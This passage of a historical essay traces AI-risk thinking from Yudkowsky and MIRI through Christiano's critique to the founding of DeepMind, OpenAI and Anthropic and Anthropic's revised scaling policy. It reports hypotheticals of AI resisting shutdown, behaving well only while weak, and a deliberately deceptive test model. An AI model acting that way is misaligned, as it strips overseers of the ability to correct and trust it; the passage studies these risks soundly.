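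Not everyone in AGI research accepted this. Ben Goertzel, who led an AI company's technical work in 2001, had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he accepted that advanced AI might be an existential risk but complained that he had never seen a clear argument for the institute's stronger claim, that an AGI without provable Friendliness would probably end in disaster. The argument he had to reconstruct himself relied on a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence. His objection is fair, because if AIs improve slowly, people may have time to notice and correct bad goals, and the million changes need not happen before anyone can check.

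In response, Yudkowsky himself stopped trying to write the AI. He said this was hard to admit among AGI researchers, who gave credit for writing code, or at least for claiming to be ready to write it. He later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier, including *Creating Friendly AI*, "completely obsolete". According to the *Timeline*, by April 2003 he was looking for talented programmers and planning a book on rationality to attract them.

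He briefly considered other routes. In a message of 9 December 2002, which a reader quoted under the 2008 post, he wrote that he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence and would offer them his ideas. But he thought they would need at least $100 million a year to get started, and that humanity wasn't paying enough attention to provide it. Computers also kept getting faster, so he went on working towards an AI, while holding himself to a private version of the conditional halt he now wants governments to impose on everyone.

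### What the AI was for

Yudkowsky said in 2008 that his childhood technophilia had broken in 2002. He remained hopeful about superintelligence. In 2001, he had described Friendliness as including "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He imagined an AI that would act as an operating system for the solar system and offer each of the six billion people then alive a choice between staying on Earth and becoming an uploaded mind with an equal share of everything else. He admitted this might be completely wrong.

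The 2004 plan was, if anything, more ambitious. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. The paper described what to do with a Friendly AI, not how to build one. Yudkowsky warned readers that he expected a new insight to make it out of date by late June, then added that the insight had come in two days.

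The aim was to avoid locking in anyone's present opinions. Yudkowsky and colleagues observed that an AI programmed with the moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. People today presumably have moral blind spots too, and an AI that extrapolated their wishes might avoid them. Critics can reasonably ask whether different people's wishes would ever converge, and who would check the machine's conclusions. Still, Yudkowsky had hardly lost faith in technology if he proposed entrusting humanity's moral progress to a machine. By 2004 he thought the machine would be much harder to build safely than he had thought in 2000, but he hoped for at least as much from it.

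### The case against giving it up

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar fears. In an April 2000 essay in *Wired*, he warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could let small groups cause mass destruction using knowledge alone. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies before anyone developed them.

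In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky objected to Joy's assumption that there was a "we" who could decide to give up AI. He argued that if humanity were united enough to do that, it could more easily have ended world hunger. Even if most countries banned AI, he argued, computers would go on improving until a disobedient state could build an AI, then a smaller faction, then a lone hacker in a basement. He suggested that advocates of stopping the progress of computers first abolish nuclear weapons as a test case, since those have few or no civilian uses.

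He thought that a failed ban would be worse than none. It would drive AI projects out of public view, end academic discussion of Friendliness and give the lead to people who cared less about it. He was also wary of regulation, because legislators would probably demand "nonoverridable" Asimov-style laws and he doubted that any court could verify that an AI had good goals. He compared such regulation to a law requiring programmers to write well-organised code, which would only make bad programmers write code that looked organised.

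He also believed that people handle such choices badly because they treat all existential risks as equally unacceptable. They may prefer a policy with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk of extinction over a policy that carries a 20 per cent risk. The first has an overall risk of 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 per cent, so the second is much safer. But this supports building Friendly AI only if building it is the 20 per cent option. If even a careful project has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, the first policy is slightly safer.

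Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against a permanent ban that every country and laboratory must obey, and weaker against one that holds for twenty years and then fails, since researchers could use those years to work on safety. In 2001 he saw little value in extra time because he expected the safety work to be a small part of the project. After 2002 it should have looked much more valuable. Yet in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he still considered the standard arguments against regulation "more or less correct". He had become more sympathetic to critics of technology, and many of his old hopes for science and private industry now seemed to him as misguided as faith in government.

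Yudkowsky made the political argument more general in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he had drafted by August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006) and published in an academic book on global catastrophic risks (Yudkowsky, 2008). He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A plan that requires every AI researcher to refrain from something fails as soon as one refuses, and he considered such plans unworkable. A plan that requires a majority, such as changing a country's laws, can succeed, but it takes a mass movement, many years and a good deal of luck. A local plan requires only one group with enough talent and money. He generally preferred local plans because he thought raising $100 million was hard but far easier than changing world politics.

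One group's Friendly AI doesn't protect anyone if another group can build a hostile one the following year. In 2001 Yudkowsky had compared a series of independent superintelligences to turning over a deck of cards, in which the ace of spades must eventually appear. For a local plan to work, the first AI would therefore have to become powerful enough to stop dangerous successors, and its builders would have to finish before anyone else.

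Commenting on the 2008 post, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, answered that there was no point in building an AI sooner if it would kill you. Yudkowsky replied that problems of Friendliness were themselves problems of AGI design, and that researchers would never see what the problem required until they stopped watching their rivals. Legg, unconvinced, wrote back that the institute was one small group among many, trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. He thought it was unlikely to finish first, and that its work was unlikely to affect the future if it didn't. Nesov and Yudkowsky had explained why the institute shouldn't put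 speed before safety, but not how it would finish first. Yudkowsky could have said in 2001 that safety would add very little time, but by 2008 he no longer knew how much it would add.

In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues considered a treaty, which might have removed the need to win. They mentioned Joy's proposal and replied that AI's enormous benefits, together with the advantage it would give over competitors, "would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce". Yudkowsky had been more dismissive in 2001, when he called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility". Now he and his colleagues recommended research on international cooperation, to avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win. They no longer cited nanotechnology, the original reason for haste, and they weren't confident that human-level AI would arrive within the next few decades.

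The Singularity Institute nevertheless made Friendly AI its main approach. In 2011 it put open problems in Friendly AI theory first among its strategies and proposed no ban or treaty. It expected that someone would eventually build a superintelligence whatever governments did, so it thought the best hope was for careful people to build it correctly before anyone else built one.

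## The MIRI research programme and its failure, 2013–2022

Yudkowsky had stopped trying to write the AI himself by the time the institute became MIRI, but MIRI still expected somebody to write one. Careful people could build a superintelligence correctly only if they first knew what "correctly" meant, so MIRI's researchers tried to work this out with mathematics.

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014. According to the introduction quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, it wanted AI designs that would behave reliably, tolerate their makers' errors and learn what to value. MIRI believed that starting the theoretical work then would make such machines easier to design later.

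Much of the work concerned a gap in the standard mathematics of decision-making, which treats an agent as separate from the world, like a chess player looking down at the board. A real AI would be part of the world it was reasoning about. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described such an agent as smaller than its environment, forced to reason about itself, and at risk of having parts that work against one another.

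### Trusting a successor

One of these problems goes back to the seed AI. A machine that redesigns itself has to decide whether to hand over control to a smarter version of itself. MIRI (2017) placed such questions under "robust delegation", which covers any case where one agent gives another a task and needs to know that the other will do it as intended.

Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. The successor will think of actions the first AI hasn't considered, so the first AI can't check them one by one. Instead, it might reason that the successor will act only when it has a proof of safety, that anything these axioms prove is true, and that whatever the successor does will therefore be safe.

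The second step is the problem, because the first AI needs to prove it from its own axioms and a result in logic called Löb's theorem prevents this. By that theorem, a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if *S* is provable here, then *S* is true" for a statement *S* only if it can already prove *S*.

Let *S* be "action 17 is safe". The first AI can prove that its successor would be right about action 17 only if it can already prove that action 17 is safe. If it could prove that the successor would be right about every action, it could also prove that every action was safe, including the disastrous ones. It can therefore trust the successor only about things it could have worked out alone, which defeats the purpose of building something smarter.

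Programmers can partly get around this by giving the first AI an extra axiom stating that the old axioms prove only truths. The AI can then approve a successor that uses the old axioms, but the successor's system is weaker because it lacks the extra axiom. An AI that starts with ten layers of such axioms can be replaced only ten times. In 2010 Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been worrying about an AI that might change its own code a million times.

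MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. It wanted a "tiling" agent, meaning one that could approve successors like itself indefinitely. In 2018, Soares reported that he had found a solution to the original version of the problem while working on something else. He said a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

A practical AI would rarely have complete proofs, so it would have to judge whether a successor was probably reliable. Ordinary probability theory is little help here, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. MIRI's best-known answer was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved.

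None of these results would have told an engineer how to build a safe AGI. Soares said MIRI was seeking "deconfusion", which he described as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As a ten-year-old he had wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. At twenty he could avoid such confusion because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts and passed them on. He thought that words like "optimization", and the idea of "aiming" an AI at a goal, were still as poorly understood as infinity had been in 1700.

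MIRI (2016) hoped that a research community would form around these problems, agree on what they were and produce formal tools for solving them. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a researcher has become less confused. Soares conceded that MIRI had mostly abstract arguments for its progress and little to demonstrate in practice.

### The least capable AGI that would be enough

In its 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI explained where this research fitted into a larger strategy. It started from a good long-term future and worked backwards, asking at each stage what would most likely have come just before. Put in the order in which they would happen, the steps are:

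1. Leading researchers steer the field towards kinds of AGI that people can understand and align.
2. A careful project gets far enough ahead of its rivals to spend a good deal of time on safety.
3. The project builds an aligned AGI with the fewest capabilities that will do the job.
4. The AGI carries out a small set of scientific and engineering tasks, which yield a technology that ends the acute risk period.
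5. Humanity takes as long as it needs to decide what future it wants, and solves the rest of the alignment problem along the way.

The third and fourth steps amount to a pivotal act. MIRI wanted the AGI to be limited because it expected every extra capability to make alignment harder. Some readers took "minimal aligned AGI" to mean a minimally aligned AGI, so MIRI added a note to clarify that it wanted developers to work as hard as possible on safety while keeping the system's abilities to a minimum.

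This was a more modest job for the first AGI than the one Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004, when he wanted the machine to work out what humanity would wish for and then act on it. MIRI now thought that anyone who tried to settle the long-term future in a hurry would make catastrophic mistakes. It still meant to take on the large questions, but postponed them to the fifth step, when nobody would be racing.

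MIRI did not intend to build the AGI itself. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the list describes what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI's own work was on the first step. The strategy still required somebody to build an AGI. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the danger, and it gave the alternatives a lower chance of success.

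It also required the project's builders to have tight security, trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good, and to be able to say what all of the AGI's important computation was for. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions.

### Private research, and a public admission

The last condition ruled out most of what was then succeeding in AI. Developers train modern systems by gradient descent, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers a little at a time to reduce the system's errors. This produces working systems without explaining how they work. Soares compared it with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. A system trained for one goal might likewise come to pursue another.

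In 2017 MIRI began looking for an alternative to gradient descent that would be just as general but transparent from the start. It planned to hire about ten researchers over two years, most of them software engineers. Its spending rose from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, although some of the 2020 spending was for moving staff during the pandemic.

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and nobody could tell in advance which new ideas would do so. Some discoveries carry little risk of this, such as interval arithmetic, which shows how large the error in a calculation might be but doesn't make the calculation faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph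 by itself, but it was central to developing the systems that can.

Soares also found that researchers held back from thinking about promising ideas when they expected to publish them, and thought more freely in private. He accepted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism. It later became clearer that secrecy also kept outsiders from judging whether the approach was hopeless or MIRI had carried it out badly, because MIRI never published the technical details.

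The announcement was hopeful. Soares wrote that "haste is essential", and that MIRI might well resolve enough of its confusion before anyone built AGI. In a footnote he said that never building AGI would be "a tragedy comparable (on an astronomical scale) to AGI wiping us out". He also said MIRI was not trying to influence or persuade anyone, since plenty of others were already doing that.

Two years later he had given up on the new research. "That project has, at this point, largely failed," he wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They gave up partly because they thought they were working to a deadline and were moving too slowly to meet it.

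After the private research failed, some staff tried to rescue it, while MIRI's older mathematical work continued in public, with new frameworks for describing agents and for reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one has considered. But MIRI's leaders had no better plan, because they were just as pessimistic about most of what other alignment researchers had proposed. MIRI listed several possible next steps, all of them research, such as housing a wider range of projects or committing to an entirely new approach. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), it scaled back its ambitions for alignment work over the next two years while it reconsidered its strategy.

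Some of MIRI's pessimism predated this failure. According to one newspaper, Soares put the chance of programming adequate safeguards into advanced AI at only 5 per cent in 2014. The research had given him and Yudkowsky something to do about a danger they already thought severe.

### "Death with Dignity"

In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". Although the title was an April Fool's joke, his pessimism was sincere. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, summarises him as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a workable plan, but that people should still do what they can to raise the log odds of survival.

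The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. If the chance of survival is 1 per cent, the odds are 1 to 99, and doubling them raises the chance to about 2 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, doubling the odds raises it to about 67 per cent. Both improvements add the same amount to the log odds, so someone who measures progress in log odds can count the first as real progress. Yudkowsky wanted people to keep making such improvements without having to believe that they would win.

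He also warned against a kind of self-deception in which a researcher who finds the situation hopeless assumes that some difficulty will turn out not to exist, and then works only on the imaginary world where it doesn't. The reply accepted the goal for the sake of argument but called the slogan depressing. Its title instead borrows an idea from card games, that a losing player should think about which cards could still win the game and play as if one of them will come.

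In a small survey the year before, five MIRI researchers had given estimates ranging from 66 to 98 per cent for the risk of AI going badly wrong. MIRI was still trying to reduce the danger, but its most prominent thinker was now telling readers to expect failure.

### One critical try

Yudkowsky gave his reasons that June in *AGI Ruin*, a list of several dozen points that he described as a set of rants. He set a low standard for success, writing that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He would settle for an AGI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and did not ask for mathematical proof or a machine that shared human values exactly.

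He thought this was possible in principle. He said people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that had turned out to work. He thought the difficulty was finding those methods without being able to fail first.

He called the first run of an AI capable of killing everyone the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody to make a second. If each attempt at a hard problem has a 10 per cent chance of success, making twenty independent attempts instead of one raises the chance of at least one success to 88 per cent, even if nobody learns from the failures.

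Yudkowsky expected that many lessons from practice on weaker systems would not carry over to stronger ones. An AI might behave well only while it was weak, as the institute had warned in 2010. He also expected abilities to grow so quickly that several safeguards might fail at about the same time.

The careful project would still need a pivotal act to stop others from building a dangerous AI, and Yudkowsky now argued that any AI able to perform one would itself be dangerous. His example was an AI that could destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He said he did not advocate this and had chosen it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act required. People had looked for a pivotal act that an AI weak enough to be safe could perform, and he thought they had failed because none existed. The 2017 strategy had depended on keeping the first AGI limited, but in 2022 he thought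 that even the least capable AGI that could perform a pivotal act would be too capable to be safe by default.

The strategy also needed an AI that would accept correction. Suppose an AI expects 10 points for finishing its task and none if people switch it off. It has a reason to keep them away from the off switch. If its programmers award it 12 points for being switched off, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If they make the two scores equal, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into its successor. Yudkowsky reported that MIRI had "tried and failed" to find a formula that avoided these problems.

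### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, whom Soares had singled out in 2018 as one of the best alignment researchers, answered within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, that this might happen abruptly, and that no existing plan was likely to work without extensive revision.

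He also accepted that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accused Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thought researchers could learn a lot that way, for example by building small models of alignment failures and setting standards for understanding a system's inner workings that current methods don't yet meet. He worried that companies could sell valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to stop and do this work. He thought this made the institutional problem much harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

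They disagreed in the same way about deception. Yudkowsky expected it to hide other problems until it was too late. Christiano replied that researchers could study deception in advance. He argued that solving it would let them go on to find the problems it would otherwise hide, and that they would lose anyway if they couldn't solve it.

Much of this depends on how suddenly dangerous abilities arrive. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly continuously and to become useful for alignment research before it could overpower humanity, so that each system would differ only a little from one that people had already tested. Yudkowsky expected a jump. If Christiano is right, people still get only one critical try, but they can learn from many earlier systems before making it. Yudkowsky showed why a mistake at that point would be fatal, but his near-certainty that people will make one also depends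 on the claim that earlier lessons won't carry over. His main evidence for that claim was an analogy with human evolution. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, since breeders choose the traits they want and can watch the results.

Christiano also doubted that MIRI's failures were good evidence of how hard alignment is. He wrote that society had put very little effort into alignment, and that MIRI would probably have failed at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. Its failure to find a formula for an AI that accepts shutdown therefore did little to show that none existed. This is a reasonable objection, especially as Soares could not say in 2020 whether the theory or MIRI was at fault. But as Christiano acknowledged, it means the difficulty is unknown, not that it is low.

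Other researchers commented on his post. One had privately drawn up a similar list of objections, and Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private, arguing that people who thought they had solutions should say so. The commenter disagreed with both men on one point, suggesting that companies might have to solve some alignment problems to sell their products, because nobody will buy an AI to run a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things.

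Some specialists have since become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. But the article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

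In 2022 Yudkowsky mentioned a worldwide halt, but only to explain why people couldn't simply decide not to build AGI. He argued, much as he had in 2001, that if the most powerful companies and countries all held back, they would only gain time unless progress in hardware and software came to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth". He did not propose trying to bring that about. Christiano agreed that preventing powerful AI would be a very hard political problem. But he thought the chance that governments would restrict powerful computers through ordinary policy was much higher than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's chance of survival. He also thought that a laboratory planning to impose such limits by force would rightly alarm every state. MIRI later turned to ordinary policy too, with far less confidence that it would work.

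## Companies founded to build AI safely

In 2010, two years after arguing with Yudkowsky about whether to solve Friendliness first, Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, a company set up to build AGI. OpenAI followed in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The founders of all three shared many of the Singularity Institute's fears about advanced AI and much of its hope for it, but thought careful people could make AI safe by building it themselves.

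### Three companies from one circle

Legg started DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, and the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. That year Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit. Through it they met Peter Thiel, an investor who was already one of the institute's main donors, and he became one of DeepMind's first backers. Legg was still worried about AI, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong he called it his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. DeepMind's more optimistic slogan was that it would "solve intelligence" and then use that to solve everything else.

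Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which alarmed the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote early in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Musk, in an email later made public in their lawsuit, that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. In December, they and several others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit. In their announcement, they warned that human-level AI could do society great damage as well as great good, and promised an institution that would put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

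All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela. Fast Company's *How Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei is keeping AI from spinning out of control* says she was in charge of safety and policy at OpenAI in 2020 and thought the company needed a fuller effort to reduce the risks. The founders said they left because they wanted a company that put safety first from the beginning. The split was not over how powerful AI would become. Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that OpenAI's leaders generally accepted his group's forecast that models would keep improving as the cost of training them rose from thousands of dollars to billions.

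Altman helped found OpenAI because he distrusted Google and did not want it to build advanced AI first. The Amodeis, who did not trust OpenAI to do the work alone, later helped found Anthropic.

### The argument for building

The case for founding such a company assumes that powerful AI is coming whatever any one group decides. Amodei gave a mild version of this argument in TIME's *Anthropic's CEO on Being an Underdog, AI Safety, and Economic Inequality* (2024). He said it might in some ways be good for the world if models stopped improving as developers made them larger, because that would restrain everyone at once. But he regarded whether they keep improving as mostly a fact of nature, and said "we don't get to choose". He was right that nobody can choose whether larger models work better, but people do choose whether to spend billions of dollars training them, and a halt would be that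 kind of choice.

If somebody will build powerful AI anyway, it seems better for careful people to be at the front. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, said that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough and that the company had to be on "the cutting edge of AI capabilities". Anthropic gives a similar reason. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024), Amodei called the dangers of AI systems "an empirical question", which the company could answer only by building and studying powerful systems.

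Vox described an example from 2023, in which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger planned to train a version of Claude, the company's chatbot, to help users openly while secretly trying to say "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to see whether the standard method of correcting a model, which uses people's judgements of its answers, would remove the deception. His colleague Jared Kaplan thought it might, since deceiving people is inefficient. Hubinger replied that in that case they might not have tried hard enough to make the model deceptive. Settling this required the sort of experiment that Christiano had recommended, since mathematics of MIRI's kind could not have done so.

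Being a leading AI company is also supposed to bring influence over other developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When new employees tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect, and politicians also listen to a company that makes a lot of money.

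Amodei's hopes are close to those of the early Singularity Institute. He began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the best way to speed up medical research. But he disagrees with MIRI about how hard it is to build AI safely. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and thinks careful builders can make the risks very small.

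Whether joining the race makes sense depends on which side of this disagreement is right. Suppose a careless company that finishes first has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 20 per cent chance. If only careless companies compete, the risk is 60 per cent. If a careful company joins and has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the risk falls to about 47 per cent. But the extra competitor may also leave everyone less time for safety. If that adds 15 points to each company's risk, the total rises to about 62 per cent, and the careful company should have stayed out. If the others then follow its example and adopt safeguards that take those 15 points off their own risk, the total is about 52 per cent, and joining was worthwhile.

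Amodei acknowledges both effects, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger. If MIRI is right that even the most careful builder would very probably kill everyone, it hardly matters who finishes first, so slowing the race is worth far more than joining it.

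Anthropic's history can support either side. In the summer of 2022 it finished training the first Claude and decided not to release it, partly because Amodei feared starting a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. One company's restraint had achieved little, as Anthropic later argued. But OpenAI's founders had also promised to be careful, and their company set off the race.

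### The promises to stop

The builders knew that competition might push them into taking risks, and two of the companies made promises to guard against this. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it was worried the last stages of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. It promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

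Under this promise, OpenAI would leave the race, but the AGI would still be built. OpenAI would also be the one to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building AGI. A company has strong reasons to find its competitors less trustworthy than itself, particularly if it was founded partly out of distrust of a competitor.

Anthropic came closer to promising a halt. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarizes the September 2023 version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptably low. If a model became able to give significant help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but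 left the higher levels largely undefined, because nobody yet knew what the models that needed them would be like.

Yudkowsky had held himself to a comparable rule after 2002, but unlike Anthropic, he had no investors and no product to sell. At first Anthropic's policy seemed to work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and in May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers about weapons.

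On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unilateral pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it had supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it could hardly do that when it wasn't sure whether its own models had crossed them.

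Governments had also moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The protections that the most powerful models would need looked too demanding for any company acting alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the policy's higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would defeat the policy's purpose.

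Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME*, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

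Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is about to | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
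| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor is level with it or ahead, and has weak protections | No promise to delay |

The third situation is the one Anthropic thought likely enough to prepare for, and the one where a promise to stop would require the greatest sacrifice. Its policy states that this situation had not yet arisen, so the company withdrew the pledge before having to keep it there. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

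In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, judged it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Supporters of a halt can accept the first point and go further, arguing that if the company best known for caution cannot promise to stop alone, voluntary promises are a poor substitute for a rule that binds everyone.

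### The charge of starting the race

Critics reply that the companies created the situation they are complaining about. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, told Axios that it was the companies' "fault that we have the race condition in the first place". Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* quotes him as adding that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case, because it had always talked so much about safety.

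Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, blames Anthropic for making the AI race respectable. He argues that if people who sincerely fear AI are willing to build it, that "makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (reported in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). The YouTuber Rob Miles, who debated him, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

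*What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a more specific complaint, that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly let early investors and staff believe the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Outsiders can't easily check private assurances, but by March 2024 Anthropic was selling Claude 3, which *TIME* described as by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public.

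It is harder to show that the companies caused the race. Google was already investing heavily in AI when it bought DeepMind, and might have reached the same point without OpenAI or Anthropic, though perhaps later. If founding a safety-focused company counts as starting the race, the charge could also apply to Yudkowsky, whose institute ran the conference where DeepMind's founders met their investor. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested him and many others in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He suggested that Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone else to speed up AGI.

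David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, has argued that if AI companies think AI is moving too fast, they can slow down without anyone's permission. In NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026), Jack Clark answered that Anthropic had slowed down several times, without saying when or for how long, and that one company's action would not relieve the pressure on the rest. In a later exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei was more specific. He wrote that Anthropic had its powerful Mythos models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in hacking. He estimated that Anthropic probably lost a good part of a lead of several months as a result. This was a real sacrifice, but delaying the sale of one model does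 not pause the training of the next.

Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, defended the strategy on 29 September 2026, after AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. "You can't do safety from second place," she said, a remark Shapira lists among the references for a later episode of his podcast. Taken literally, this would justify almost any speed, since every company that fell behind would have to speed up for the sake of safety. Calvin included the remark in his list of complaints, and Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better. He still maintained that the Race to the Top is far more effective when the company pursuing it is at the frontier. In his November essay he added that it works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which contradicts Heck's claim.

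A lead could also help if the company eventually used it to work on safety. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause to work on alignment. That closely resembles MIRI's 2017 strategy, but CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, much less time than MIRI had hoped for.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build it first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely. Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to specify in advance what evidence would require it to stop. Anthropic now says that the science of testing models is not developed enough to give decisive answers.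 The decision would therefore rest on the judgement of a company that is trying to stay ahead of its competitors.

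## The spring of 2023: the pause letter and the call to shut it down

Until the end of 2022, people who feared advanced AI rarely proposed slowing it down. Both MIRI and the new companies had assumed that nobody could prevent its arrival. In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of people signed a letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months, and Yudkowsky wrote that the signers should have asked for far more.

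### Why so few people had suggested it

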